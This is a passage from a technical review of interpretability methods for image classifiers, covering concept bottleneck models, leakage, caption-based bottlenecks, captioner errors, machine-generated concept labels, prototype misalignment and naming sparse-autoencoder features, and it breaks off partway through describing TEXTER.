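De Santis and colleagues also measured how well the concept layer predicts GPT-4.1's labels on test images. They used ROC-AUC, the chance that a random image labelled "present" scores higher than a random image labelled "absent". Guessing gives 50%. The average was 90.0% for birds, 88.9% for ImageNet and 80.6% for skin lesions. For the worst tenth of concepts, it was 79.1%, 78.4% and 67.0%.

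These scores show that the layer can learn the labels, but not that the labels are right. The scores may also be inflated, because half of the images were chosen for strongly activating a feature of the same classifier, which should make them easier to separate from the rest.

Naming a concept cost $0.02 and labelling its images cost $0.14, so ImageNet's 2,648 concepts cost about $424, including about $371 for labelling. The same calculation gives $44 for the birds and $12 for the skin lesions. Labelling took about two minutes per concept, or nearly four days for ImageNet.

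Showing GPT-4.1 one image at a time would improve the labels but raise the cost of labelling ImageNet to about $9,250. M-CBM still avoids much of the work by labelling only about 1,000 images per concept. The modified VLG-CBM runs an object detector on every image for every concept, which De Santis and colleagues estimate would take about 300 days on one GPU for ImageNet.

### High accuracy with meaningless names

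Classification accuracy can stay nearly the same even when the quality of the concepts drops sharply. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the open model InternVL3.5, the average ROC-AUC of the bird concepts fell from 90.0% to 74.5%, but classification accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 71.4%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell much further, from 72.2% to 56.8%. They suggest that leakage may have kept the bird model accurate, since telling 200 species apart takes less information than telling 1,000 varied classes apart.

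*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* describes bottlenecks whose concepts had no visual meaning, being either random strings such as "hboxpfschan" or terms from Roman law. These bottlenecks still classified more than 85% of images correctly across 100 ImageNet classes.

The explanation is simple algebra. Suppose that a network outputs two features, *a* and *b*, and a meaningless concept layer converts them into two scores:

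pizza = *a* + *b*

tractor = *a* − *b*

If a class depends only on *a*, the final layer can recover *a* as (pizza + tractor) / 2. Neither name is related to the class, but the scores together contain all the information in the features.

Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version. Let *d* be the number of features, *k* the number of concepts and **w** the weights of a linear classifier that uses the features directly. Let λ be the largest variance of the features in any direction. If the concept layer's weights are random, the best linear classifier on top of it reproduces the direct classifier's score with an average squared error of at most

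λ (1 − *k*/*d*) ‖**w**‖²

when *k* is less than *d*, and with no error when *k* is at least *d*. M-CBM's bird model has 278 concepts for 512 features, so random concepts would already reduce this limit by 54%.

The effect is also large in practice. Srivastava and colleagues tested a layer of 512 random, untrained concepts on the birds, allowing an average of five non-zero weights per class. This layer reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for the label-free CBM, whose concepts had sensible names, and 75.8% for their own VLG-CBM. On ImageNet, the random layer reached 41.5%, below both the label-free CBM (60.3%) and VLG-CBM (73.2%).

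Srivastava and colleagues recommend limiting the number of concepts per class to control leakage. De Santis and colleagues found that this doesn't protect VLG-CBM, which labels each concept only on images of the class it was written for. Learning a concept is then almost the same as learning the class. When they replaced the concepts with meaningless phrases such as "bird pizza", the classifier nearly matched the original with an NCC of only 1.5. When every concept was labelled on all the images, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random names.

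M-CBM passed the same test only in part. Its real names did better than random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similar from about 10 upwards. Its accuracy at an NCC of 5 is therefore better evidence for the names than its accuracy at higher NCCs. Even at 5, the gap supports the list as a whole and doesn't show that any particular name is right.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a non-linear concept layer, so that the two layers no longer reduce to a single linear one. With this change, replacing sensible concepts with random words lowered accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes by about 25 percentage points. But the model scored 85.5% with sensible concepts, so it must still have scored about 60% with random words, compared with 1% for guessing.

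That model also uses a KL term, which pulls its class probabilities towards those of a classifier trained directly on the features. The term raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, but it does not involve the concepts, so the gain is not evidence for or against the concept names. The researchers call for further checks for leakage.

PCBM-ReD's accuracy needs the same caution. Gong and colleagues report an average of 86.97% across 11 datasets, against 87.38% for a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image vectors. PCBM-ReD classifies versions of those vectors rebuilt from its phrases. If the rebuilt vectors are close to the originals, accuracy will be close too, whatever the phrases mean. The vectors do seem to be close, since the two methods' accuracies differed by no more than 0.3 percentage points on any of the 11 datasets when both classified images without any training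 on the dataset.

The algebra also applies to some KL-trained bottlenecks, such as the Locality-aware CBM, whose concept and class layers are both linear. Its KL term affects only where each score comes from. The Minimal CBM's penalty on leakage offers some protection, but it had only a modest effect on the bird photographs. For either family, high accuracy doesn't show that the descriptions can be trusted.

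### Classifying from captions

Some researchers use the caption as the bottleneck instead of concept scores. Yamaguchi and Nishida's Explanation Bottleneck Model (XBM) was an early example. A captioner writes a sentence about the photograph, and a classifier predicts the class from that sentence. The two networks train together, using only class labels.

Training the captioner for accuracy alone ruined its captions. For a photograph of a lynx, it wrote "when" over and over. Yamaguchi and Nishida therefore added a KL term that keeps the captioner's word probabilities close to those of a frozen copy. They approximate this term by training the captioner to reproduce a caption generated by the copy. The term keeps the captions fluent, but it doesn't measure whether the classifier uses what they describe.

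In the main version, the classifier also receives features of the image, so the caption is not a true bottleneck. When Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced the captions with random words, accuracy on the birds fell from 81.0% to 44.4%. They take the drop as evidence that the explanations are reliable. But random words contain no information about the bird, and guessing among 200 species would give 0.5%, so the remaining accuracy must come from the image features. The drop may also exaggerate the role of the captions, since the classifier had never seen random words in training.

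They also tested versions that classify from the text alone. With BLIP, an older captioner, ImageNet accuracy was 18.3% from text alone and 67.8% when the classifier also had image features. With a version of LLaVA-1.6, the figures were 73.7% and 74.4%. Captions from a better model can therefore carry almost all the information the classifier needs. However, information can still leak through the captions, because joint training rewards any wording that helps the classifier, whether or not it describes the image.

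Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, remove the image features and the joint training. Their model, CaBM, works as follows:

1. A frozen captioner, Qwen3-VL-2B, writes five captions for each photograph.
2. A program replaces class names and broader category terms with a general phrase such as "the object".
3. RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers train for this task, predicts the class from each caption.
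4. The model averages the five sets of class scores.

CaBM classified 76.9% of the birds correctly. On ImageNet, with three captions per image from a larger version of Qwen3-VL, it reached 73.9%.

Cagliyan and colleagues find concepts by erasing a phrase from a caption and measuring how far the score for the correct class falls. They group similar phrases and rank each group by its total effect. The drop in score is more direct evidence of what the classifier uses than a captioner's guess about a feature. But they measure it only on training images that the classifier got right, so phrases that cause mistakes may never appear in the list.

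They also took the 20 classes that the model misclassified most often and added the top concept of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy on these birds rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. This confirms that the text affects the prediction, but it doesn't show that the added phrases were true of the photographs. Some improvement was expected, because the method picks phrases that raise the score for the correct class.

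In another test, replacing VLG-CBM's concepts with CaBM's raised accuracy on the birds from 75.8% to 76.3%. If that test kept VLG-CBM's class-by-class labelling, phrases like "bird pizza" might have done almost as well.

### Can a text-only bottleneck leak?

Cagliyan and colleagues call CaBM "leakage-free" by construction. They are right that the classifier receives only text and that training cannot make a frozen captioner encode hidden signals in its wording. But leakage is any information about the class that a concept's name doesn't cover, and captions can carry it in several ways.

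The most obvious shortcut is naming the class. The program removes only the terms on its list, so a scientific name, a nickname or a misspelling could get through. A description can also identify a class without naming it. For example, a language model trained on that fact can infer "northern cardinal" from "the state bird of Ohio", which describes nothing in the photograph.

The captioner may also recognise the species and describe it from memory. If a caption mentions a cardinal's red crest when a branch hides the head, the explanation will still seem to be based on the image. Removing the word "cardinal" doesn't prevent this.

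The wording could also contain more subtle clues. If Qwen tends to write "plumage" for some species and "feathers" for others, RoBERTa can learn the difference. The replacement phrase could also help, since it shows where the captioner used a forbidden name. An auditor reading the captions would probably miss both patterns.

Cagliyan and colleagues argue from the design and report no measurement of leakage. A simple check would be to black out the crest in photographs of cardinals, caption them again and count how many captions still mention the crest. If many do, and accuracy hardly falls, the captions reflect knowledge of the species as well as what is visible.

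CaBM makes some shortcuts easier to find. If it relies on the word "beach" to recognise a turtle, erasing the word should reveal this. But this works only if the captioner mentions the beach, and its instructions ask mainly for attributes such as colour, shape and texture. Cagliyan and colleagues acknowledge that CaBM can't be attached to an existing image classifier to explain it, so an auditor could learn from CaBM that captions of turtles mention the beach, but not whether the classifier under review uses it.

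## When does a caption misdescribe the image patch?

A caption misdescribes a patch if it mentions something the patch doesn't show, regardless of what the classifier uses. Captioners make this mistake because certain things usually appear in similar scenes, because of how researchers display the patch, or because the images are unlike those they were trained on. The mistake does the most harm when a captioner repeats it on every similar image.

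### Objects that the captioner expects

A captioner may mention a gull's webbed feet because the gull is at sea, even if its feet are under water. *Seeing What's Not There* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured how often multimodal models make this kind of mistake. Its method, SpurLens, searches for the cues that most affect whether a model reports an object. For LLaVA and the object "bird", the strongest cue was a feeder, which could make the model report a bird where there was none.

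For each object, GPT-4 proposes 32 cues, which are things that often appear with the object but are not part of it. An object detector then scores a large set of images for each cue. Hosseini and colleagues take the 50 or 100 images with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest, and check by eye that the detector was right. They ask the model under test, in three wordings, whether the object is in each image. They do this once with images that contain the object and once with images that don't, and report the cue that makes the largest difference.

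The results for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, were as follows (in percent, averaged over objects):

| Model | Finds the object, cue present | Finds the object, cue absent | Reports a missing object, cue present | Reports a missing object, cue absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL | 94.5 | 81.5 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2 | 94.8 | 82.0 | 16.1 | 3.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.3 | 81.5 | 20.4 | 2.8 |
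| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6 | 69.7 | 9.8 | 1.1 |

Context therefore causes the models to overlook objects in unusual places and to report objects that are absent from familiar ones. Llama-3.2 is also the captioner in PCBM-ReD.

These figures are for the worst cue for each object, so a typical cue has a smaller effect. Picking the largest of many differences also inflates the result, although SpurLens found larger gaps than a baseline that picked the largest from several random rankings. The models date from 2024, and newer captioners may do better. A model may also be more likely to answer a false "yes" when a question names the object than to mention the object wrongly in an open description.

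Hosseini and colleagues also deleted the pieces of the image that covered the object before the model's vision encoder processed them. LLaVA-1.6 still reported the object in 38.6% of the COCO images with the strongest cue and 16.5% of those without it. The rates for Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2 were about 34% and 15%. The deleted pieces may leave a hole in the shape of the object, which could reveal what it was. But on completely black images, Qwen2-VL still reported the object 5.5% of the time and Llama-3.2 4.0%, while LLaVA-1.6 never did.

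Hosseini and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the vision encoder. They trained simple classifiers on an encoder's features and found a gap of about six percentage points between images with and without the cue, similar to the gap for Qwen2-VL as a whole. This suggests that the encoder is responsible, but the classifiers could have learned the association from their own training photographs. If the encoder is at fault, CLIP is a weak check on LLaVA's captions, because LLaVA's encoder is the image half of CLIP and both may make the same mistake.

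### Why recurring mistakes survive a summary

Refinement removes many random errors. Suppose a captioner describes each of a prototype's top 20 images separately, and the summary keeps only what at least half of the captions mention. If the captioner wrongly mentions webbed feet in 10% of its captions, and these errors are independent, the chance that this error appears in ten or more of the 20 captions is about seven in a million.

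Now suppose the captioner wrongly mentions webbed feet whenever a photograph shows open water, and a tenth of all photographs do. The overall error rate is still 10%. But a prototype's top images tend to resemble one another, and if 16 of the 20 show water, 16 captions will mention webbed feet. The summary will then present webbed feet as the clearest feature the images share.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. LLaVA-1.6's error rate averages about 20% for images with the strongest cue. If errors are independent, the chance that at least half of the captions are wrong is about 0.3% at that rate and 59% at a rate of 50%. Hosseini and colleagues found that the rates vary widely between objects, so the average is a poor guide to the worst cases.

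M-CBM's captioner gives one answer for all the images, so errors can't cancel out across separate captions. Its non-activating images help if they also show water, because the captioner should then falsely detect webbed feet in both groups and look for another difference. If they show only dry land, they reinforce the mistake.

*Symbal* (2026) describes a method for searching for "systematic misalignments", errors that a captioner tends to repeat when an image has a particular visual feature. The method takes a set of images with their captions, uses existing models in two stages to find such a pattern, and describes it in words. It needs no access to the captioner.

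The test consisted of 420 datasets of natural or medical images, each with a known recurring error. The method identified the error in 268 of them (63.8%), nearly four times as many as the closest alternative. An auditor could use it to find suspicious patterns, but it would miss more than a third of errors like these. The detection rate also doesn't measure how often the method would report a pattern in captions that have none.

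### Mistakes caused by the display

The skin-tone concepts that M-CBM produced for ordinary moles may be an example of this. De Santis and colleagues suspected that the highlighting caused them but did not test this. One test would be to name the same features again using a thin outline or a crop instead of the highlight. If the skin-tone words disappeared, the highlight would be the likely cause, but if they remained, the features might really respond to skin.

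De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label bird photographs for named attributes and found that adding a reference grid of correct examples raised its agreement with the human labels from 65.9% to 69.5%. They suggest that labelling the photographs one at a time works better still because images in a grid interfere with one another. A name based on a grid may therefore include a detail from the wrong image.

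Hiding part of an image can also cause mistakes. Among COCO images without the strongest cue to an object, LLaVA-1.6 reported an absent object as present in 2.8% of ordinary images, but in 16.5% of images from which Hosseini and colleagues had deleted the object. The deletion itself may not explain the whole difference, because a scene that once contained the object probably still has weaker cues to it. But Hosseini and colleagues also point out that the damaged images are unlike anything the models were trained on. The same concern applies to methods that black out everything except the patch, which remove misleading context but give the captioner a kind of image that is rare in its training data.

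### Specialist images

Gong and colleagues suggest that general-purpose captioners may struggle to describe skin tumours in the proper terms, and that captioners trained on medical images might do better. They didn't measure the captions' accuracy. PCBM-ReD's classification accuracy on skin lesions was 1.8 percentage points below that of a classifier trained directly on the image vectors, the largest shortfall on any of the 11 datasets, but this could have causes other than inaccurate captions.

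In the published explanations, "Mix of brown, black, gray colors" is the leading concept for both a basal cell carcinoma, which is a cancer, and an ordinary mole. The phrase may be true of both, but it would not help a doctor tell them apart. GPT-4.1 used more technical language for M-CBM, including "blue-white veil", which dermatologists treat as a warning sign of melanoma. But its use of the term does not guarantee that the patch shows such a veil.

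*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well concept bottleneck models recognise seven types of skin lesion, though it did not test captions. Two models that learned the concepts from CLIP had ROC-AUC scores of 56% and 57%. VLG-CBM, which learned them from the object detector Grounding DINO, scored 50%, no better than guessing. A bottleneck trained on experts' labels reached 91%, so the images contain the necessary information. These concepts are diagnoses, and a general model might do better with visible properties such as colour or an irregular border.

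### When a model's answers become training labels

Many concept bottlenecks use a model's answers as labels for training, so a labelling mistake can become part of the new classifier. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, which first appeared as a 2025 preprint, compared such labels with the reference labels supplied with three datasets:

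- Shapes3D, computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts.
- CelebA, photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as hair colour and glasses.
- The 200 bird species, with 112 concepts.

They used CLIP, Grounding DINO and a small version of LLaVA to decide which concepts each image contained. The table gives average precision and recall, in percent:

| Labels from | Shapes3D | Faces | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
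| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

No model was best on all three. The poor results on Shapes3D are surprising, since its concepts are simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues think the artificial scenes are too unlike the models' training images. Grounding DINO's result on birds may make it look better than it is, because if the comparison kept VLG-CBM's class-by-class labelling, many wrong answers would have been impossible.

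The resulting bottlenecks often classified well despite poor concepts. On Shapes3D, the label-free CBM had an F1 score of 96% for the final class but a concept score of only 31%, while a CBM trained on the true concept labels scored 99% on both. It is unclear exactly what the concept scores measure. Debole and colleagues describe them as ROC-AUC scores, but some are as low as 17%, far worse than guessing. *Concepts Worth Having* reports 45% to 91% for the same types of model on the same datasets, so Debole and colleagues' figures probably come from a different measure. In both papers, the concepts in these models were usually much less accurate than those learned from human labels.

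Debole and colleagues also measured leakage. They ranked the concepts by how closely their true labels relate to the class, then predicted the class from only the least related ones, once with the true labels and once with the model's scores. If the scores predict the class better, they contain extra information. Leakage was measured from 0 to 100% and averaged over different numbers of concepts. On faces, where the task was to predict gender, it was 99% for the bottleneck trained on LLaVA's labels and 41% for the one trained on human labels. On birds, it was 2% or less for every model trained on machine labels. The bird result is weak evidence against leakage, because the true labels of a few bird attributes may already identify the species, in which case the measure could detect little extra information.

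### Random and consistent label errors

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show mathematically why consistent errors do more harm. Suppose that a concept layer has learned to reproduce a model's labels as well as it can. Let *c̃*(*x*) be the model's label for image *x*, *c*(*x*) the true label, and **f**(*x*) the classifier's features. The direction in which the layer would still have to change to fit the true labels is proportional to

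average over images *x* of (*c̃*(*x*) − *c*(*x*)) **f**(*x*)

If this is zero, any wrong labels have done no harm. That happens when the labels are right, but also when the errors are unrelated to the features.

For example, take four photographs of birds without webbed feet, two at sea and two on land. Let one feature be +1 for sea and −1 for land, and average it over the four photographs, counting correctly labelled ones as 0. If the model wrongly reports webbed feet in one photograph of each kind, the average is (1 − 1)/4 = 0, and the errors don't teach the concept layer to associate webbed feet with the sea. If both errors are at sea, the average is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and the layer learns to treat the sea as evidence of webbed feet, even though half of the labels are wrong in both cases.

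Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on artificial pictures of single objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture. The labels came from CLIP, Grounding DINO and DINOv3 (another image model that can be matched with text), not from a captioner. For comparison, they also took the true labels and changed a quarter of them at random. The results, in percent, were:

| Source of labels | Concepts match the training labels | Concepts match the truth | Class accuracy, trained class layer | Class accuracy, true rule |
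| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth with random errors | 75 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 79 | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 85 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 74 | 85 | 100 | 4 |

With random errors, the concept layer recovered almost all the true labels, even though a quarter of its training labels were wrong. Random errors don't average exactly to zero, because they always add a concept where it is absent and remove it where it is present, but this only pulls the scores towards the middle without reversing their order. With CLIP's labels, the layer matched its training labels slightly better but was right about the concepts only 56% of the time.

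The last two columns show how a trained class layer hides labelling errors. Its accuracy is nearly perfect in every row because it learns whatever combination of scores identifies the class. The true rule works only if each score measures the concept it is named after, so a red striped square must score highly for "red", "striped" and "square". With Grounding DINO's labels, this rule was right only 4% of the time, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing among 36 classes. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present. Answering "absent" is usually correct for any single concept, because each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, but the object can't be identified if the concepts it does have are marked absent.

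Some measurements fit this account less well. Schmalwasser and colleagues also compared the direction the layer learned for each concept with the correct direction. The cosine similarity was only 0.02 for both the random errors and Grounding DINO's labels, so it did not distinguish the good concepts from the bad. They also propose ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the classifier's features. Grounding DINO ranked best of the three by that measure, although its concepts were the least useful under the true rule. The size of the errors matters as well as their pattern, and measuring either requires some true labels.

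Correct labels can also fail if they come from a different set of images. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a concept layer on correctly labelled abstract patterns, it identified 98% of concepts correctly on those patterns but only 77% on the pictures of objects. Under the true rule, class accuracy fell to 21%. An auditor who borrows examples of "striped" from another collection should check that the concept layer still recognises stripes in the images under review.

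### Is LLaVA or CLIP the better judge?

Zhao and Mac Aodha (2025), in *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search*, compared LLaVA-1.6 with CLIP for scoring whether a concept is present in an image. Their method sorts unlabelled images by a criterion that the user names, such as bird species. A language model proposes concepts, and either CLIP or LLaVA scores every image for each concept, CLIP by similarity and LLaVA with a number from 0 to 10. The method then groups images with similar scores, measures how well separated the groups are, and prompts the language model for better concepts.

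CLIP's scores produced more accurate groups than LLaVA did on 12 of the 16 criteria. Accuracy on bird species was 57.8% with CLIP and 52.7% with LLaVA, and on aircraft models it was 34.5% with CLIP and 28.7% with LLaVA. LLaVA did slightly better on texture, human actions and both colour tests.

This is only indirect evidence about which model scores concepts more accurately, because Zhao and Mac Aodha checked the groups and not the individual scores. CLIP's finer scale gives the grouping step more information, some of which may have nothing to do with the concept's name. LLaVA was also still improving. Between the tenth and fifteenth rounds, its accuracy on birds rose from 48.6% to 52.7%, while CLIP's stayed at about 58%. In Debole and colleagues' direct comparison with reference labels, LLaVA was more accurate than CLIP on birds and faces and less accurate on Shapes3D. An auditor therefore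 can't assume that either model will be more accurate on a new set of images.

### How much the remedies help

A better captioner reduces some errors. When the strongest cue was present, GPT-4o-mini reported objects that weren't there about half as often as LLaVA-1.6, but it also overlooked more real ones. Zhao and Mac Aodha got better groups when they replaced LLaVA-1.6 with LLaVA-OneVision or GPT-4o. In M-CBM, replacing GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5 lowered the concepts' average ROC-AUC on birds, ImageNet (by 18 percentage points) and skin lesions (by six), though each captioner supplied its own test labels.

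Changing the request gives mixed results. On one set of images with the strongest cue, LLaVA-1.6 reported an object that wasn't there 12.5% of the time. Asking it to describe the image first lowered this to 5.6%, but the share of real objects it found without the cue also fell, from 85.2% to 72.0%. Telling it to concentrate on key details and ignore misleading background raised false reports to 24.6%. A majority vote over differently worded questions lowered them only slightly, from 12.5% to 11.0%, but didn't make LLaVA miss more real objects.

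That vote used one model several times. Voting across different models could remove more errors, because Hosseini and colleagues found that models often react to different cues. For instance, context strongly affected LLaVA-1.6's recognition of snowmobiles but hardly affected Qwen2-VL's. A vote still cannot correct a mistake that most of the models share, and the SpurLens tests did not measure how common such mistakes are.

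The largest measured improvements came from human labels. *Concepts Worth Having* introduces VH-CBM ("Vision-plus-Human-guided CBM"), which learns concepts from a few hundred labelled images. It places every image in the vector space of CLIP or DINOv3 and uses a Gaussian process to estimate a new image's concepts from the labelled images near it. A labelled image's influence falls with distance *d* in proportion to exp(−*d*²/2ρ²), where the model learns the scale ρ from the data. The factor is 0.61 at a distance of ρ and 0.01 at 3ρ. If no labelled image is close, the estimates have high uncertainty, and researchers can ask people to label the concepts with the most uncertain estimates.

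The table gives the F1 score for concepts, in percent, using 340 labelled images and the CLIP version of VH-CBM:

| Images | Best model with machine labels | Ordinary CBM, 340 images | VH-CBM, 340 images | Ordinary CBM, all human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes3D | 57 | 77 | 91 | 99 |
| Faces | 58 | 60 | 69 | 77 |
| Skin lesions | 42 | 56 | 67 | 65 |
| Birds | 79 | 70 | 82 | 86 |

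The benefit was greatest on unfamiliar and specialist images, where machine labels were worst. On birds the gain was only three points, although the DINOv3 version reached 89%. VH-CBM's probabilities were also more trustworthy. Its calibration error, the mismatch between stated probabilities and how often the concepts are present, was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the models with machine labels.

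Labelling the 340 images is considerable work, even though they are only 0.7% to 7% of each training set. With 112 bird concepts, it could take up to 38,000 yes-or-no decisions. Whether the labels correct a recurring mistake depends on which images people label. If a model associates webbed feet with water, the labelled images must include some birds at sea without webbed feet or some web-footed birds on land. If only 1% of photographs are like these, a random sample of 340 would contain three or four.

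## When does an accurate caption misstate what the classifier uses?

A captioner receives images but has no access to the classifier's computation, so it describes whatever is noticeable to it. Elhadri and colleagues object to explaining prototypes with vision-language models for this reason, since the text shows only what that model "sees" in the patch. A completely accurate description can still be unfaithful because the classifier may have responded to something outside the patch, the feature may have several triggers, the example images may share a property that doesn't affect the feature, or the feature may hardly affect the decision.

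### Evidence from outside the patch

ProtoPNet uses an enlarged map of scores to locate the patch it displays. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), this assumes that the network preserves spatial information, so that each cell describes the part of the photograph at the same position. But every layer mixes neighbouring cells, so the final vector for a cell can depend on a much larger area than the cell nominally covers.

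Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, used bird photographs to test whether a prototype's score depends only on the pixels inside its displayed rectangle. For each photograph, they took the highest-scoring prototype and searched for changes to the pixels outside its rectangle that would lower the score as far as possible, leaving the pixels inside unchanged. In one example, the score fell by 75%.

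These are worst-case changes, so they don't show how much an ordinary background contributes. Sacha and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models to give similar scores when everything outside the displayed region is masked. This helped all four models they tested, but the extra computation made training take about 40% longer.

Elhadri and colleagues list this misalignment among the open problems of part-prototype models, along with others that affect captions. A rectangle often contains several things, and viewers may pick the one they expected. The network's similarity scores can also differ from people's judgments. In one published example, bird patches that look dissimilar to people scored between 0.960 and 0.993. Retraining the model can produce different prototypes, so a description may apply to only one trained copy.

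Vision transformers add to the difficulty because their attention layers let every patch draw on every other patch. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested transformer classifiers that credit their decisions to parts or prototypes. In one test, they encoded each part with no other patches present. In another, they painted over a part with the image's mean colour and measured how much evidence the model still credited to it. The table gives some of the results for 200 bird species, in percent:

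| Model | Original accuracy | Parts encoded alone | After retraining | Evidence left after hiding the part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet (on a transformer) | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 82.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 66.0 |

The first drop in accuracy overstates how much these networks depend on context, because they were not trained on isolated parts. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy after retraining. The last column matters more for captions. A captioner might correctly describe one of ProtoPNet's parts as a "black-tipped tail", but about 84% of the evidence credited to a typical part remains when that part is hidden.

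The painted area itself probably explains little of the 84% of the evidence that remained. Tomczyk and colleagues also built a classifier, IsoPartFormer, that computes each part's score from that part's pixels alone, and only 5.9% of its evidence remained in the same test. The contributions it assigned to parts also predicted the effect of removing a part much better, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the existing models. IsoPartFormer classified 91.9% of the birds correctly, so restricting each score to one part's pixels reduced accuracy only slightly. The restriction guarantees only where the evidence comes from, so a caption could still name a part's shape when the classifier uses its colour.

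An accurate caption can also misstate what activates a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they call "Despair". In one image, the feature activates most strongly on a patch of background floor, but the evidence for it comes from spilled pills elsewhere. A captioner given only that patch could accurately report a floor and miss the pills.

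Han and colleagues estimate how much each input patch contributed to a feature's activation by tracing the activation backwards through the network. They tested the estimates by adding patches to a blank image, starting with those estimated to contribute most. The feature's activation recovered faster than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active. They also checked 100 features in each layer by hand. The peak activation was rarely in the wrong place in early layers, but it was in the wrong place for about 14% of features in layer 22. The peak patch is therefore a reasonable guide for most features, and for the others a researcher could give the captioner the patches that contributed most.

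### Features with several triggers

M-CBM and similar methods prompt the captioner for one concept that the example images share. If a feature responds to two unrelated things, an accurate caption may describe only one of them.

Suppose 80% of the images that activate a feature show red feet and 20% show red buoys. If a researcher picks ten of these images at random, the chance that none shows a buoy is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If buoys activate the feature less strongly than feet do, the ten strongest images may never include one. The captioner will then output "red feet", which is true of all ten. An auditor who relied on that caption would not expect a harbour scene to activate the feature.

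Choosing examples from a wider range of activations makes the buoys more likely to appear, but the captioner must still describe both in one phrase. The caption might be "red objects near water". This is true of every example, but it also covers red boats, which the feature may ignore. Elhadri and colleagues point out that ambiguous prototypes also undermine methods in which people remove unwanted prototypes, because a reviewer can't sensibly keep or reject a prototype that stands for several concepts.

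Other features activate only for a combination of visual elements. Han and colleagues report that their "Despair" feature is active only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face. "Spilled pills" would be an accurate caption, but pills alone would not activate the feature. Their "roaring face" feature also needs a combination: eyes, a nose and an open mouth.

Features that summarise a whole image can combine many more cues. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied such features in a vision transformer, which keeps one summary vector alongside the vectors for individual patches. They traced features of the summary vector back to SAE features of the patches. The main contributors to one summary feature included separate patch features for an object's presence, colour and shape. The researchers also tried to control summary features by changing the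 patch features behind them, and needed about 32 patch features to do this more selectively than by following the summary feature's gradient. A three-word name for such a feature probably leaves out most of what it depends on.

### Properties that the examples happen to share

Even a feature with a single trigger can get the wrong name if its example images have something else in common. Gu and colleagues give the example of a bird feature whose strongest images show pale tail feathers. Based on these images, the feature might represent the tail's paleness, pose or prominence, or the fact that the bird is flying.

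They separate these possibilities by changing the feature and turning the result back into a picture, much as Meissen and colleagues did to make counterfactual images. Here, though, they edit individual patches, and only those where the feature is strongest. To multiply a feature's activation *z* by γ, they add (γ − 1)*z* times the feature's direction to the patch's vector. Raising the tail feature's activation made the tail brighter and whiter, which suggests that the feature represents colour rather than pose or flight.

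To measure how much this helps, Gu and colleagues chose 1,000 SAE features and, for each, five pairs of photographs that were similar overall but activated the feature very differently. GPT-5.6-Terra had to predict which photograph in each pair activated the feature more, using different kinds of evidence about the feature. Guessing would score 50%. The ranges below cover two vision models, and the first column also covers two sets of bird photographs and one of cars.

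| Evidence given to GPT-5.6-Terra | Birds and cars | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text description only | 59.0–62.8 | 71.1–74.1 |
| Strongly activating images | 61.0–67.4 | 71.8–74.7 |
| Strongly and weakly activating images | 67.9–73.2 | 73.5–76.9 |
| Both, plus the edited images | 69.2–74.8 | 73.9–76.2 |

The same model had written the descriptions from the strongly activating images, so it lost some information when it put the images into words. On birds and cars, the descriptions were only modestly better than guessing. The test was deliberately hard because the photographs in each pair were so alike, and a description that failed it could still be good enough to tell apart very different things, such as a gull and a dumbbell.

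Weakly activating images helped more than edited ones. The edited images improved the result in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, usually by one or two percentage points. But they can also mislead, because when the researchers fed them back into the vision model, individual patch features had changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. An auditor should check that an edit changed the feature before using the edited image to name that feature.

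### TEXTER and features that don't affect the decision

A feature can be active, correctly named and almost irrelevant to the prediction. The opening example in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) is a photograph that a classifier labels "cat". An older method, Text-To-Concept, explains the decision as "cushions". It converts the classifier's features for the whole photograph into CLIP's vector space and picks the closest phrase, so it tends to describe whatever dominates the picture. The paper's own method, TEXTER, gives "whisker spots".

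TEXTER first identifies the features that contributed to the decision, and only then looks for words:

1. An SAE converts the classifier's features into a longer vector **z** in which only 10% of the entries can be active.
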